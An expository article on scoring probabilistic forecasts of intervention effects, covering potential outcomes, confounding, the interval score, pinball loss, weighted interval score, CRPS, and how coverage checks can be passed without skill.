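# Interval scores and squared bias for judging probabilistic causal forecasts

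## Predictions of what an intervention would do, and what it takes to score them

A probabilistic causal forecast predicts, with stated uncertainty, what would happen if someone took a particular action. A ministry might use one to decide whether to fund a programme, or a doctor to choose between two drugs. Such forecasts are harder to judge than weather forecasts because part of what they describe never happens. Two measures of their quality are the interval score, which penalises a forecast for the width of its range and for any outcome outside it, and squared bias, which measures how far the point predictions err in one direction.

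An adviser might predict that a cash transfer to poor families, conditional on their children attending school, will raise enrolment by 4 percentage points, with an 80% interval from 1 to 7 points. The 4 is the point forecast, the adviser's single best estimate. The range from 1 to 7 is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the unknown value with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Statisticians write the nominal level as 1 − α. Here it is 80%, so α is 0.2, the probability the adviser assigns to the true value falling outside the interval.

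In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers to spread probability over the possible effects of a hypothetical transfer programme in a place where 90% of children already attended school. They compared these forecasts with estimates from 36 studies of real programmes. Within the range of 0 to 10 percentage points (attendance can rise by at most 10 points from 90%), the estimates averaged 4.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The officials' point forecasts varied about as much as the study results did. But each official's distribution was narrower than the typical researcher's, although the officials knew the programmes less well. Vivalt and Coville suspect that the officials were individually too sure, which the point forecasts alone could not have shown.

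### Potential outcomes

The adviser's forecast compares outcomes with and without the intervention. For any unit (a child, a village, a patient), these potential outcomes are written Y(1) and Y(0), respectively, and the difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the unit's treatment effect. Holland (1986) set out this model in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin, and stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The adviser's "4 points" has no definite meaning until the adviser says whether the alternative is no programme at all or, say, free school meals.

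Once a village receives the money, Y(1) is observed and Y(0) becomes the counterfactual outcome, the one the village would have had under the other action. Holland called the impossibility of observing both on one unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For example, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course will never have a test score from the same year on the standard course. Even flicking a light switch and watching the light shows the switch's effect only if the light would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the lamp had been flickering all evening, the inference would be unreliable.

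Holland described two ways to deal with the missing outcome. A scientist can assume that a piece of equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, and use yesterday's reading as the missing outcome. A statistician can estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), so different units can supply the two averages. Both methods depend on assumptions that no one can fully test.

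### Observing and intervening

Everyday records do not supply those two averages directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the families in a region live near a secondary school and half live far from one. Without a grant, 90% of the near families and 60% of the far families enrol their children, and a grant adds exactly 4 points in each group. If 80% of the near families and 20% of the far families apply for and receive the grant, enrolment is 88% among recipients and 66% among the rest, a gap of 22 points. But enrolment would be 79% if the ministry gave the grant to every family and 75% if it gave the grant to none.

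The 88% is P(Y | X), the probability of enrolment among families who have the grant. The 79% is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of enrolment when someone intervenes to give families the grant. They differ because distance to school is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of an intervention. A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a rule for each variable that gives its distribution from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the rule for X with the fixed value x, which removes all arrows into X, and leaves every other rule unchanged. In the grant example, setting the grant removes the arrow from distance to grant but keeps the arrows from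 distance and from grant to enrolment.

Forecasting software can easily return the wrong one of these quantities. Some recent time series models accept a planned future path for a control variable, such as a price or a dose, and planners treat the difference between the forecasts under two plans as an effect. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four such models on simulated series in which the true effect of a unit change was 1. Bai made the same comparison with each model after two kinds of history, one in which a hidden common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and one in which the control moved independently of that cause. The estimates were on average 0.57 to 0.95 higher after the confounded history, whereas a model that had recovered the effect would have returned the same number after both.

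Some error was unavoidable there, since the history did not determine the effect while the common cause was hidden. But gaps of 0.40 to 0.78 remained even when Bai supplied the common cause and its future values, enough information for ordinary regression to get the answer right. Better training of the usual kind would not fix this, because Bai proved that even the best possible predictor of observational data will return the association rather than the causal effect unless the variables it conditions on remove the confounding. An interval around such an estimate may account correctly for noise and still be built around the wrong value.

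### Three targets and their intervals

The forecast "enrolment will rise by 4 points" could refer to the outcome in one village under the transfer, the effect in one village, or the average effect over many villages. These need intervals of very different widths.

Suppose the adviser relies on a pilot that gave the transfer to 30 villages picked by lottery and withheld it from 30 others. Average enrolment was 79% with the transfer and 75% without. The standard deviation across villages was 10 points in the first group and 8 in the second, so the standard error of the difference in averages is √(10²/30 + 8²/30), or about 2.3 points. Under a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side. The interval for the average effect is therefore 4 ± 3, which is the adviser's range from 1 to 7. The table adds the other two targets, assuming that effects differ between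 villages with a standard deviation of 6 points.

| Target of the forecast | 80% interval | Sources of width |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect over all villages | 1 to 7 points | Chance in the make-up of the two groups |
| Effect in one village | −4 to 12 points | The same, plus differences in effect between villages |
| Enrolment in one village with the transfer | 66% to 92% | Error in the estimated average, plus all differences between villages |

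If the interval for the average effect, 1 to 7, were applied to single villages, it would contain the true effect in about 38% of them, even if its centre were exactly right. Having four times as many villages would lower that share to about 20%, because the interval would narrow to 2.5 to 5.5. The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of villages, but adding villages doesn't reduce the differences between them.

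Real effects vary a good deal. In *School Subsidies for the Poor*, Schultz (2000) evaluated PROGRESA, a Mexican programme of this type, and found an average gain of about 3.5 points across grades, but 11.1 points among children who had just completed grade 6, when many leave school. J-PAL, a research centre for randomised evaluations of anti-poverty programmes, reports no significant effect on 10-year-old boys and a gain of 14 points for 14-year-old boys.

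A conditional average treatment effect is still an average over a group, made up of units that share recorded characteristics such as age and grade. Narrowing the group helps only as far as those characteristics explain why effects differ. Zachariah and Stoica (2017), in *Model-Robust Counterfactual Prediction Method*, point out that a treatment may raise the average outcome even though many individuals would do better without it. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, give the example of a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. In their simulations, 95% intervals for the conditional average from two popular methods, causal forests and the X-learner, covered individual effects poorly, as expected, since neither method was designed to cover them.

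The standard deviation of 6 points for the effects in individual villages was an assumption, and the pilot could not have supplied it. No village belongs to both groups, so nobody can tell whether the villages that do well with the transfer are the ones that would have done well without it. The pilot's results are consistent with a standard deviation of effects anywhere from 2 to 18 points. Many methods set the width of an interval from the size of past errors, but *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* (2020) points out that past errors in individual effects are unobservable too.

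The task is easier for a village that has already received the transfer. Its Y(1) is on record, so the forecaster needs an interval only for Y(0) and can subtract it from Y(1). For a new village, both outcomes are missing. Lei and Candès describe one solution, which is to build an interval for each outcome and subtract one from the other. This is safe but tends to produce wide intervals. Wang and Qiao (2025) say in *Conformal Inference of Individual Treatment Effects Using Conditional Density Estimates* that existing methods for individual effects often give intervals wider than necessary, and they propose a way to narrow them.

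### Where the truth comes from

Scoring a forecast requires comparing it with the true value. If the ministry pays the transfer, we can eventually observe Y(1) and score a forecast of it, but scoring a forecast of the effect also requires Y(0), the outcome without the transfer, which we can't observe.

Researchers can fill the gap with a simulator, running the same starting state with and without the intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with copies of a saved strategy game. They can also run a randomised experiment, in which a lottery decides who receives the intervention. The two groups then differ beforehand only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. Or they can use a period or a unit in which nobody intervened, where the recorded outcome is Y(0) and the true effect is zero. Schultz did this with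 two survey rounds from before PROGRESA began, and found no significant difference in enrolment between the localities that later received grants and those that did not.

Each of these has drawbacks. A simulator gives exact answers about an artificial world. An experiment measures effects in the real world, but its result is an estimate. An adviser who knew the true average effect exactly would still differ from the result of a 60-village pilot by more than 3 points about one time in five. Experiments are also often infeasible. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using simulators in *WhatIf-Bench*, where they impose effects of known size on simulated power grids, road traffic and similar systems.

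A researcher who simulates an intervention must also decide how to handle random noise. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) distinguishes two ways to produce the branch with the intervention. If the researcher draws new noise, the result is a sample from P(Y | do(X)), and the two branches differ from the first step, before the intervention has had any effect. If the researcher reuses the noise from the original run, the branches are identical until the intervention starts, and every later difference is due to it. New noise is adequate for scoring a forecast of an outcome. Scoring a forecast of one unit's effect requires the shared noise, because otherwise differences in noise between the two runs would be counted as part of the true effect.

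### Coverage and proper scoring rules

A single comparison shows little, because an 80% interval should miss the true value one time in five. Over many forecasts, one can compute the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and compare it with the nominal level. Coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A scoring rule assigns each forecast a number based on the forecast and the true value. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper, so an adviser who believes the 80% interval is 1 to 7 cannot expect a better score by reporting a wider or narrower one.

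This guarantee holds only if the forecast does not influence which action people take. Boeken and colleagues show how it fails, with an example adapted from earlier work. Two options have success chances of 50% and 25%, and a decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25, because the decision-maker takes the 50% option. A forecaster who falsely puts that option at 20% and correctly puts the other at 25% expects about 0.19, because the decision-maker now takes the other option. The false forecast improves the expected score and is never checked, because nobody takes the option it describes. A simulator that scores every branch removes this incentive, as does an experiment that assigns the options at random,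 regardless of the forecast.

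## How the interval score charges for width and for misses

Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of an interval with nominal level 1 − α, and let y be the true value. The interval score is

- u − l, if y lies inside the interval;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y lies below l;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y lies above u.

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α. Each unit of distance therefore adds 10 to the score at the 80% level, where α is 0.2, and 40 at the 95% level, where α is 0.05. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for an interval from 10 to 20.

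| Outcome | Score at the 80% level | Score at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 21 | 20 | 50 |
| 25 | 60 | 210 |

The penalty for a miss is larger at the 95% level because a forecaster who claims 95% should miss less often. The score is the same wherever the outcome falls inside the interval, so outcomes of 11, 15 and 19 all score 10. The point forecast doesn't enter the formula, so researchers interested in point error have to measure it separately.

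Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, point out that the score stays the same if we add a constant to l, u and y, or reverse the sign of all three. So for villages that have already received the cash transfer, a study can score either the counterfactual outcome or the effect and get the same result. Suppose enrolment in such a village is 80%. A forecaster who puts enrolment without the transfer between 70% and 78% also puts the effect between 2 and 10 points. If enrolment without the transfer would have been 68%, the effect was 12 points, and both intervals miss by 2 points. At the 80% level, both score 8 + 20 = 28.

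Multiplying l, u and y by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant, so outcomes with large values dominate an average over many forecasts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues think this is right for epidemics, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur (*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, 2021). Their argument doesn't justify averaging scores for enrolment in percentage points with scores for income in dollars, because converting the dollars to pesos would change the average.

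### Why the honest interval has the best expected score

The interval score is proper because the expected score is lowest when each end of the interval leaves a probability of α/2 beyond it. Raising the upper end u by a small step always adds that step to the score through the extra width. If the true value lies above the interval, the step also shortens the miss, which reduces the score by 2/α times the step. The expected reduction is therefore the step times 2/α times the probability of a value above u. Raising u lowers the expected score if that probability is greater than α/2, and lowering u does so if it is smaller. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. For an 80% interval, a small step outward adds its own length to the score and subtracts ten times that length if the true value falls beyond that end, so widening lowers the expected score until the chance of a miss on that side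 has fallen to 10%.

The derivative of the expected score with respect to u is 1 − (2/α)P(Y > u). It never falls as u rises, so the expected score is lowest where the derivative is zero.

Suppose the adviser's belief about the average effect is a normal distribution with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The adviser can then expect the following results from four reports, all labelled as 80% intervals.

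| Reported interval | Chance of containing the true value | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5.5 | 48% | 3.0 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 to 7 | 80% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| −2 to 10 | 99% | 12.0 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| −1.4 to 6.1 | 80% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

The honest report, 1 to 7, has the best expected score. The interval from −1.4 to 6.1 also has an 80% chance of containing the true value, but its expected score is worse because the remaining 20% is split unevenly, with 1% below the interval and 19% above.

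The endpoints with the best expected score are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, where the quantile at level τ is the value with probability τ below it. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, call the score consistent for the interval between these two quantiles. The score rewards honesty only about these quantiles, so a forecaster who gets both right but is badly wrong about the probabilities between and beyond them has the same expected score as one who is right about everything.

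### Why the penalty grows with distance

A simpler score, which subtracts a penalty for width and adds a fixed credit whenever the interval contains the true value, can reward forecasters for feigning certainty when they are least certain. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem, known as Casella's paradox. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of width, the credit is 1, and the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the forecaster reports their true 80% interval, the expected credit is 0.8 and the width penalty is 0.256σ. If they report a single point, the penalty and the expected credit are both 0. Once σ is above about 3.1, the single point has the better expected score.

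At the 80% level, a single point at the centre of the distribution has an expected interval score of about 8.0σ, compared with about 3.5σ for the honest interval. Lower scores are better, so the honest interval does better however large σ is.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found a similar collapse when they simulated 100,000 forecasts of an artificial series. The uncertainty about the next value in the series depends on the current value. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, all of which contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The scores in the table are on the scale of the formula with 2/α.

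| Type of 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.2 |

The narrowest type of interval keeps its average width small by shrinking to a single point when uncertainty is highest. A researcher who checked overall coverage and then picked the smallest average width would have chosen it. The interval score favours the true quantiles because the narrowest type misses when outcomes are most spread out, so its misses tend to be large.

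Gneiting and Raftery also tried the interval score on 16,015 real forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The average of the runs had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13, too small by a factor of about 1.55. They multiplied the spread by a factor r, built intervals from the result, and looked for the r with the best average score. It was 1.56 for 50% intervals and 1.72 for 90% intervals. They then did the same with the probability that the forecast gave to values within 1 millibar of the outcome, an improper score that meteorologists had used to assess real forecasts. The best r under that score was 0.02, which amounts to forecasting with almost no uncertainty.

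In the same data, coverage reached the nominal level only at larger factors, 1.78 for the 50% intervals and 2.11 for the 90% intervals. This results from using one factor for all the intervals and is not a failure of the interval score. Raising r widens each interval in proportion to its own spread, so at the best r the misses make up a share α only when we weight each forecast by its spread. Coverage counts every miss equally, so if the narrowest intervals miss most often, coverage will be too low at the r with the best score. The data did contain cases in which the five runs nearly coincided. A forecaster who could set each interval separately would not face this conflict between score and coverage.

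### Two pinball losses

Since each end has its own target quantile, we can also score the ends one at a time. The usual score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss, also known as the quantile loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, it is

- τ(y − q), if y lies above q;
- (1 − τ)(q − y), if y lies at or below q.

At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 for an outcome 1 unit above the forecast and 0.1 for an outcome 1 unit below it, so the best forecast is the value with 90% of the probability below it. At τ = 1/2, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction, and the best forecast is the median. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, credit the loss to Koenker and Bassett, who introduced it in 1978 to fit regression models for quantiles.

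The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for l at level α/2 and one for u at level 1 − α/2. For an 80% interval from 10 to 20, α is 0.2, and the ends are forecasts of the 10% and 90% quantiles. If the outcome is 21, the loss is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 for the lower end and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the upper end. The losses sum to 2, and multiplying by 2/α = 10 gives 20, as before.

For an outcome y inside the interval, the losses for the lower and upper ends are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). They sum to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width, u − l. The position of the outcome inside the interval doesn't matter because moving it towards one end lowers the loss for that end by as much as it raises the loss for the other.

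Many machine-learning models learn quantiles by minimising pinball loss. Because of the identity, a model that does this for the 10% and 90% quantiles together is also minimising the interval score for 80% intervals.

### Origins and conventions

Gneiting and Raftery (2007) trace the interval score back at least to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), who both used it in decision theory as a utility function for someone choosing an interval. Many authors still call it the Winkler score. Hamill and Wilks (1995) used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in a weather-forecasting contest and saw no obvious way to game it. Gneiting and Raftery explained why by deriving the score from a general family of proper scores for quantiles. Organisers of large forecasting competitions in energy and retail sales have adopted versions of it.

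Versions of the interval score and the pinball loss differ in scale and sometimes in sign, so published numbers may not be directly comparable. In their 2004 report, Gneiting and Raftery reversed the sign of the interval score and multiplied it by 2α, so the interval from 10 to 20 with outcome 21 scores −8 instead of 20. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) documents a software package whose pinball loss carries an extra factor of 2, so the interval score is the sum of the package's pinball losses divided by α rather than multiplied by 2/α.

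### Several levels at once, and the CRPS

A single interval says little about the rest of the forecaster's distribution. Forecasters can report more of it by giving a median m and several intervals at different levels. Bracher and colleagues describe the usual way to score such a report, the weighted interval score. For K intervals with levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α_K, it is

WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2)IS₁ + … + (α_K/2)IS_K] / (K + ½),

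where IS₁ to IS_K are the ordinary interval scores. The weight α/2 cancels the price 2/α. Each interval therefore contributes α/2 times its width, plus the plain distance of any miss. High-level intervals lose their very steep penalties, and a wide 95% interval costs little for its width.

Suppose the adviser reports a median of 4, a 50% interval from 2.4 to 5.6 and an 80% interval from 1 to 7, and the true effect turns out to be 8. The 50% interval has a width of 3.2 and misses by 2.4, so it contributes 0.25 × 3.2 + 2.4 = 3.2. The 80% interval has a width of 6 and misses by 1, so it contributes 0.1 × 6 + 1 = 1.6. The median misses by 4 and contributes half of that, which is 2. The total is 6.8, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 2.72.

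With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At every threshold x, the forecast gives a probability that the true value is no higher than x, and the truth is simply yes or no. The CRPS adds up the squared differences over all thresholds. An equivalent formula is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. This version is handy for simulation models, whose output is usually a set of draws.

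For the adviser's full normal distribution and a true effect of 8, the CRPS is 2.76. The weighted interval score, which uses only the median and two intervals, is close at 2.72, and the absolute error of the median is 4. If the true effect is 4, the CRPS is 0.55, the weighted interval score is 0.56, and the absolute error is 0. Stated uncertainty therefore makes both probabilistic scores lower than the absolute error when the median is far off, and higher when the median is exactly right. If a forecaster reports a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare point and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale.

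The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. This format suited the outbreak because numbers varied too much between places and weeks for any fixed set of bins to work. Bracher and colleagues applied several scores to 26 models from the 2016/17 flu season to see how much information the format loses. The weighted interval score with 11 intervals agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS.

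### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

Many different intervals contain the true value with probability 80%. The interval score rewards the equal-tailed one, which leaves a 10% probability on each side. Some forecasters aim for the shortest interval instead. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, like the normal, but differ if it is skewed. Treatment effects could easily be skewed, for instance if a programme does little in most villages and a great deal in a few.

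Askanazi and colleagues give an example using the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, whose density is highest at 0 and falls steadily from there to 1. They compare the shortest 75% interval with an equal-tailed one whose ends a forecaster has set slightly too high. The table adds the exact equal-tailed interval.

| 75% interval | Ends | Chance of containing the true value | Width | Expected score |
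|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 0.129 | 75% | 0.129 | 0.288 |
| Equal-tailed | 0.013 to 0.188 | 75% | 0.174 | 0.255 |
| Equal-tailed, with errors | 0.023 to 0.214 | 70% | 0.190 | 0.262 |

The interval with errors has a better score than the shortest interval, even though it is wider and contains the true value less often. The 25% of probability that the shortest interval excludes is all in the long upper tail, where misses can be large.

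A quantity is elicitable if some score has its best expected value only when the forecaster reports that quantity correctly. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the shortest interval isn't elicitable for many practically relevant classes of distributions, so no alternative to the interval score can reward reporting it in general.

An example they take from Frongillo and Kash shows why. Distribution A spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 20% between 2 and 5, so its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1. Distribution B spreads the 80% evenly between 0 and 2 instead, so its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2. If a forecaster thinks A is right with probability 99% and B with probability 1%, the interval from 0 to 1 contains only 79.6% of the combined probability. The shortest 80% interval is therefore 0 to 2, and this remains true however small the probability of B becomes.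 But expected scores change gradually with that probability. Any score that strictly favours 0 to 1 under A must still favour it when B is unlikely enough, so the forecaster would do best by reporting 0 to 1, which is the wrong interval.

The general proof relies on distributions with gaps, regions of zero probability next to the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting left the question open for mixtures of normal distributions, which have no gaps. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues independently reached the same negative result for the shortest interval in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019). They also found that an interval is elicitable if its definition fixes one end at a constant or at a given quantile.

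Whole-number outcomes cause a smaller problem. Brehmer and Gneiting consider an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which could be the number of children in a family who enrol. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all count as equal-tailed 80% intervals and have an expected score of 3. Extending the 1 to 2 interval down to 0 adds 1 to the width and removes a 10% chance of a penalty of 10, so the expected score stays the same. A forecaster therefore can't use the score to choose between 80% coverage and 100%.

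### Can anyone rank interval forecasts?

Askanazi and colleagues concluded that ranking interval forecasts is difficult and "perhaps unsolvable". They imagine a researcher who receives two long series of intervals and the outcomes. The researcher knows that both series are labeled, say, 90%, but not whether the forecasters meant to leave a 5% probability on each side.

They set two requirements for a good loss function. First, it should trade width against coverage without falling into Casella's paradox, and have its lowest expected value at the shortest interval with the right coverage. Second, the researcher should be able to compute it without knowing the process behind the data or the quantiles the forecasters had in mind. The losses they examined met both requirements only in special cases, such as normal distributions. The interval score fails with the skewed distribution above. Losses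 based only on width and on whether the interval contained the outcome get closer, but they need a constant that depends on the unknown true distribution. The common rule of insisting on correct coverage first and then preferring the narrower interval can't rank two series that both fall short of 90%, because it rejects both. They recommend asking for whole distributions instead of intervals.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the researcher states the two quantile levels in advance. A forecaster who knows that an 80% interval means the 10% and 90% quantiles has a definite target, and the interval score is proper for it. Askanazi and colleagues accept that such losses are reasonable when the quantiles are known, but they disagree with Brehmer and Gneiting about whether a score should favour the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting take the impossibility result as a reason to stop asking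 for shortest intervals, since there is no obvious way to give forecasters an incentive to report them truthfully.

Another reason to prefer equal-tailed intervals is that they carry over when a positive quantity is squared or converted to logarithms. If 1 to 7 is the equal-tailed interval for the quantity, then 1 to 49 is the equal-tailed interval for its square. Shortest intervals don't carry over in this way, so someone using them to forecast incomes could give conflicting answers in dollars and in log dollars. Askanazi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback themselves.

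Their objection still applies to old forecasts that don't specify their quantiles. Some Bayesian analyses, for example, report the region of highest probability density, which is not equal-tailed when the distribution is skewed. Scoring those regions as equal-tailed intervals would penalise the analysts for reporting a different kind of interval. Researchers who have the full distributions can compute the right quantiles. Otherwise, the comparison is safe only if the distributions were roughly symmetric.

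### Is the price of a miss arbitrary?

The penalty of 2/α follows from the nominal level and equal tails. Askanazi and colleagues give a more general form of the score, with a penalty of λ₁ for each unit by which the outcome falls below the interval and λ₂ for each unit above it. Forecasters then get the best expected score by leaving a probability of 1/λ₁ below the interval and 1/λ₂ above it. Equal tails that add up to α have a probability of α/2 each, so both penalties must be 2/α. If an organiser asked for 80% intervals but set both penalties at 5 instead of 10, forecasters would do best to report 60% intervals. If both penalties were 2, they would do best to report the median as both ends.

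The penalties for misses above and below the interval can differ if misses on one side are worse. For example, an organiser could penalise an 80% interval by 40 for each unit the true value lies above it and by about 5.7 for each unit the true value lies below it. The best report would then run from the 17.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. It would still contain the true value with probability 80%, but the true value would lie above it with probability only 2.5%.

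We can still choose the nominal level and how penalties grow with distance. Brehmer and Gneiting show that many scores are proper for equal-tailed intervals. If the outcome is always positive, for instance, we could take logarithms of l, u and y first, and the score would penalize misses by their proportional size. They found that the interval score is essentially the only one of its family that treats both sides alike and stays the same when we shift the interval and the outcome together. These conditions are sensible for effects measured in percentage points, but may be less so for outcomes that grow exponentially, such as cases early in an epidemic.

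The penalty may still differ from the harm a bad forecast does. Bracher and colleagues discuss this with two forecasts of the number of hospital beds a region will need. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The true number turns out to be 190, far above both means. The weighted interval score gives the forecast with the higher mean a lower penalty, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to the truth. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, slightly favours the other, because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The forecast with the higher mean was probably more useful to a hospital manager. Its 95% quantile was 128 beds, against 118 for the other, so a manager who prepared for the pessimistic case would have had ten more beds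 ready.

Health agencies can adapt the weighted interval score to their own priorities, since it stays proper with any non-negative weights. An agency that worries most about extreme surges could give the 95% and 98% intervals more than their usual weights of α/2, which are 0.025 and 0.01. If a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences, Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate. The choice of score can change the ranking of models a great deal. Two of the 26 flu models had comparatively good interval scores but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores, because their central forecasts were fairly accurate but they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. However, the logarithmic score requires a probability for every possible outcome, which a set of intervals doesn't provide.

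## What coverage checks see and what they miss

A coverage check compares the share of intervals that contain the true value with the nominal level. If only 88 of 100 intervals labelled 95% contain the truth, the forecaster has almost certainly been too confident. Smaller gaps could be due to chance. For 100 independent intervals, each with a 95% chance of containing the truth, the standard error of the share is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. A perfect forecaster will usually get between 91 and 99, but a forecaster whose intervals contain the truth only 90% of the time will too, about 45% of the time. With 1,000 intervals, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. The standard error is larger at lower nominal levels, for instance 4 points for 100 intervals at the 80% level.

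These figures are correct only if misses are independent, which they aren't when several questions come from one study. Suppose an adviser forecasts the effect of a cash transfer on enrolment, attendance and test scores, for girls and for boys, and a single experiment measures all six effects. If the villages without the transfer happened to have a bad year, all six measurements will be too high. The adviser may also have misjudged the programme as a whole, which would make the forecasts miss together too.

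The usual correction for correlated misses divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per study and ρ is the correlation between misses within a study. For 100 questions from 20 studies, with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so the 100 questions are equivalent to about 45 independent ones. The standard error of coverage at the 95% level then rises from 2.2 percentage points to 3.2. If all the questions in a study are always hit or missed together, the 100 questions are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.9 points.

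In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen introduced a separate test for clustered misses in forecasts made in sequence. His method records each forecast as a hit or a miss, then checks whether misses are as frequent as the nominal level implies and whether they cluster in time. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) object in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* that a series of hits and misses leaves out how large the misses were and covers only one nominal level at a time.

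### Passing the check without skill

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a coverage check. The effect of a programme on enrolment must lie between −100 and 100 percentage points, so that interval always contains it. A forecaster who reports this interval in 95% of cases, and a single point in the rest, will have 95% coverage. If the quantity had no natural limits, the forecaster could get the same coverage by reporting unlimited intervals in 95% of cases and empty ones in the rest.

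The interval score makes this trick obvious. Under the adviser's belief about the average effect, the honest 95% interval has an expected score of 10.9. The forecaster who uses the trick scores 200 in most cases because of the interval's width, and about 75 in the others, where the forecast is a single point at 4. The average is 194. An unlimited interval would have an infinite score.

Checking average width alongside coverage would catch this forecaster too, but would miss a subtler one. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine two doctors who must give 60% intervals for recovery times. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells three-quarters of his patients, picked at random, 0 to 5 years, and tells the rest that they will recover immediately.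 Both have 60% coverage (Bob's is 0.75 × 80%), but Bob's average width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4.

Bob's interval score is worse than Alice's whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. At the 60% level, each year by which an outcome misses the interval adds 5 to the score. Moving the upper end from 4 to 5 years adds 1 to the width and reduces the average penalty by at most 2, because only 40% of patients are still ill after year 4. Bob therefore gains at most 1 over Alice on three-quarters of his patients. On the other quarter, his intervals are 4 years narrower, but the average penalty rises by at least 8 because at least 40% of the outcomes miss by 4 more years, so he loses at least 4. Averaged over all patients, he gains at most 0.75 and loses at least 1. The expected score from choosing between intervals at random is the weighted average of their expected scores, so it can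 never be better than the score from always giving the better interval.

The trick also works on real data. Min and colleagues applied it to a standard method on ten data sets, after adding a constant to the outcomes so that the point forecasts were all off by a similar amount. An interval around such a forecast must be wide to contain any outcomes, and widening it slightly more then raises coverage a lot. The trick shortened the average interval on nine of the ten data sets. On STAR, a set of school test results from Tennessee, it cut the average width from 10.14 to 9.63 and left coverage at 91%. The constant there was 5, so each single-point forecast would have missed by roughly 5, which would have added about 100 to the interval score while reducing the width by about 10.

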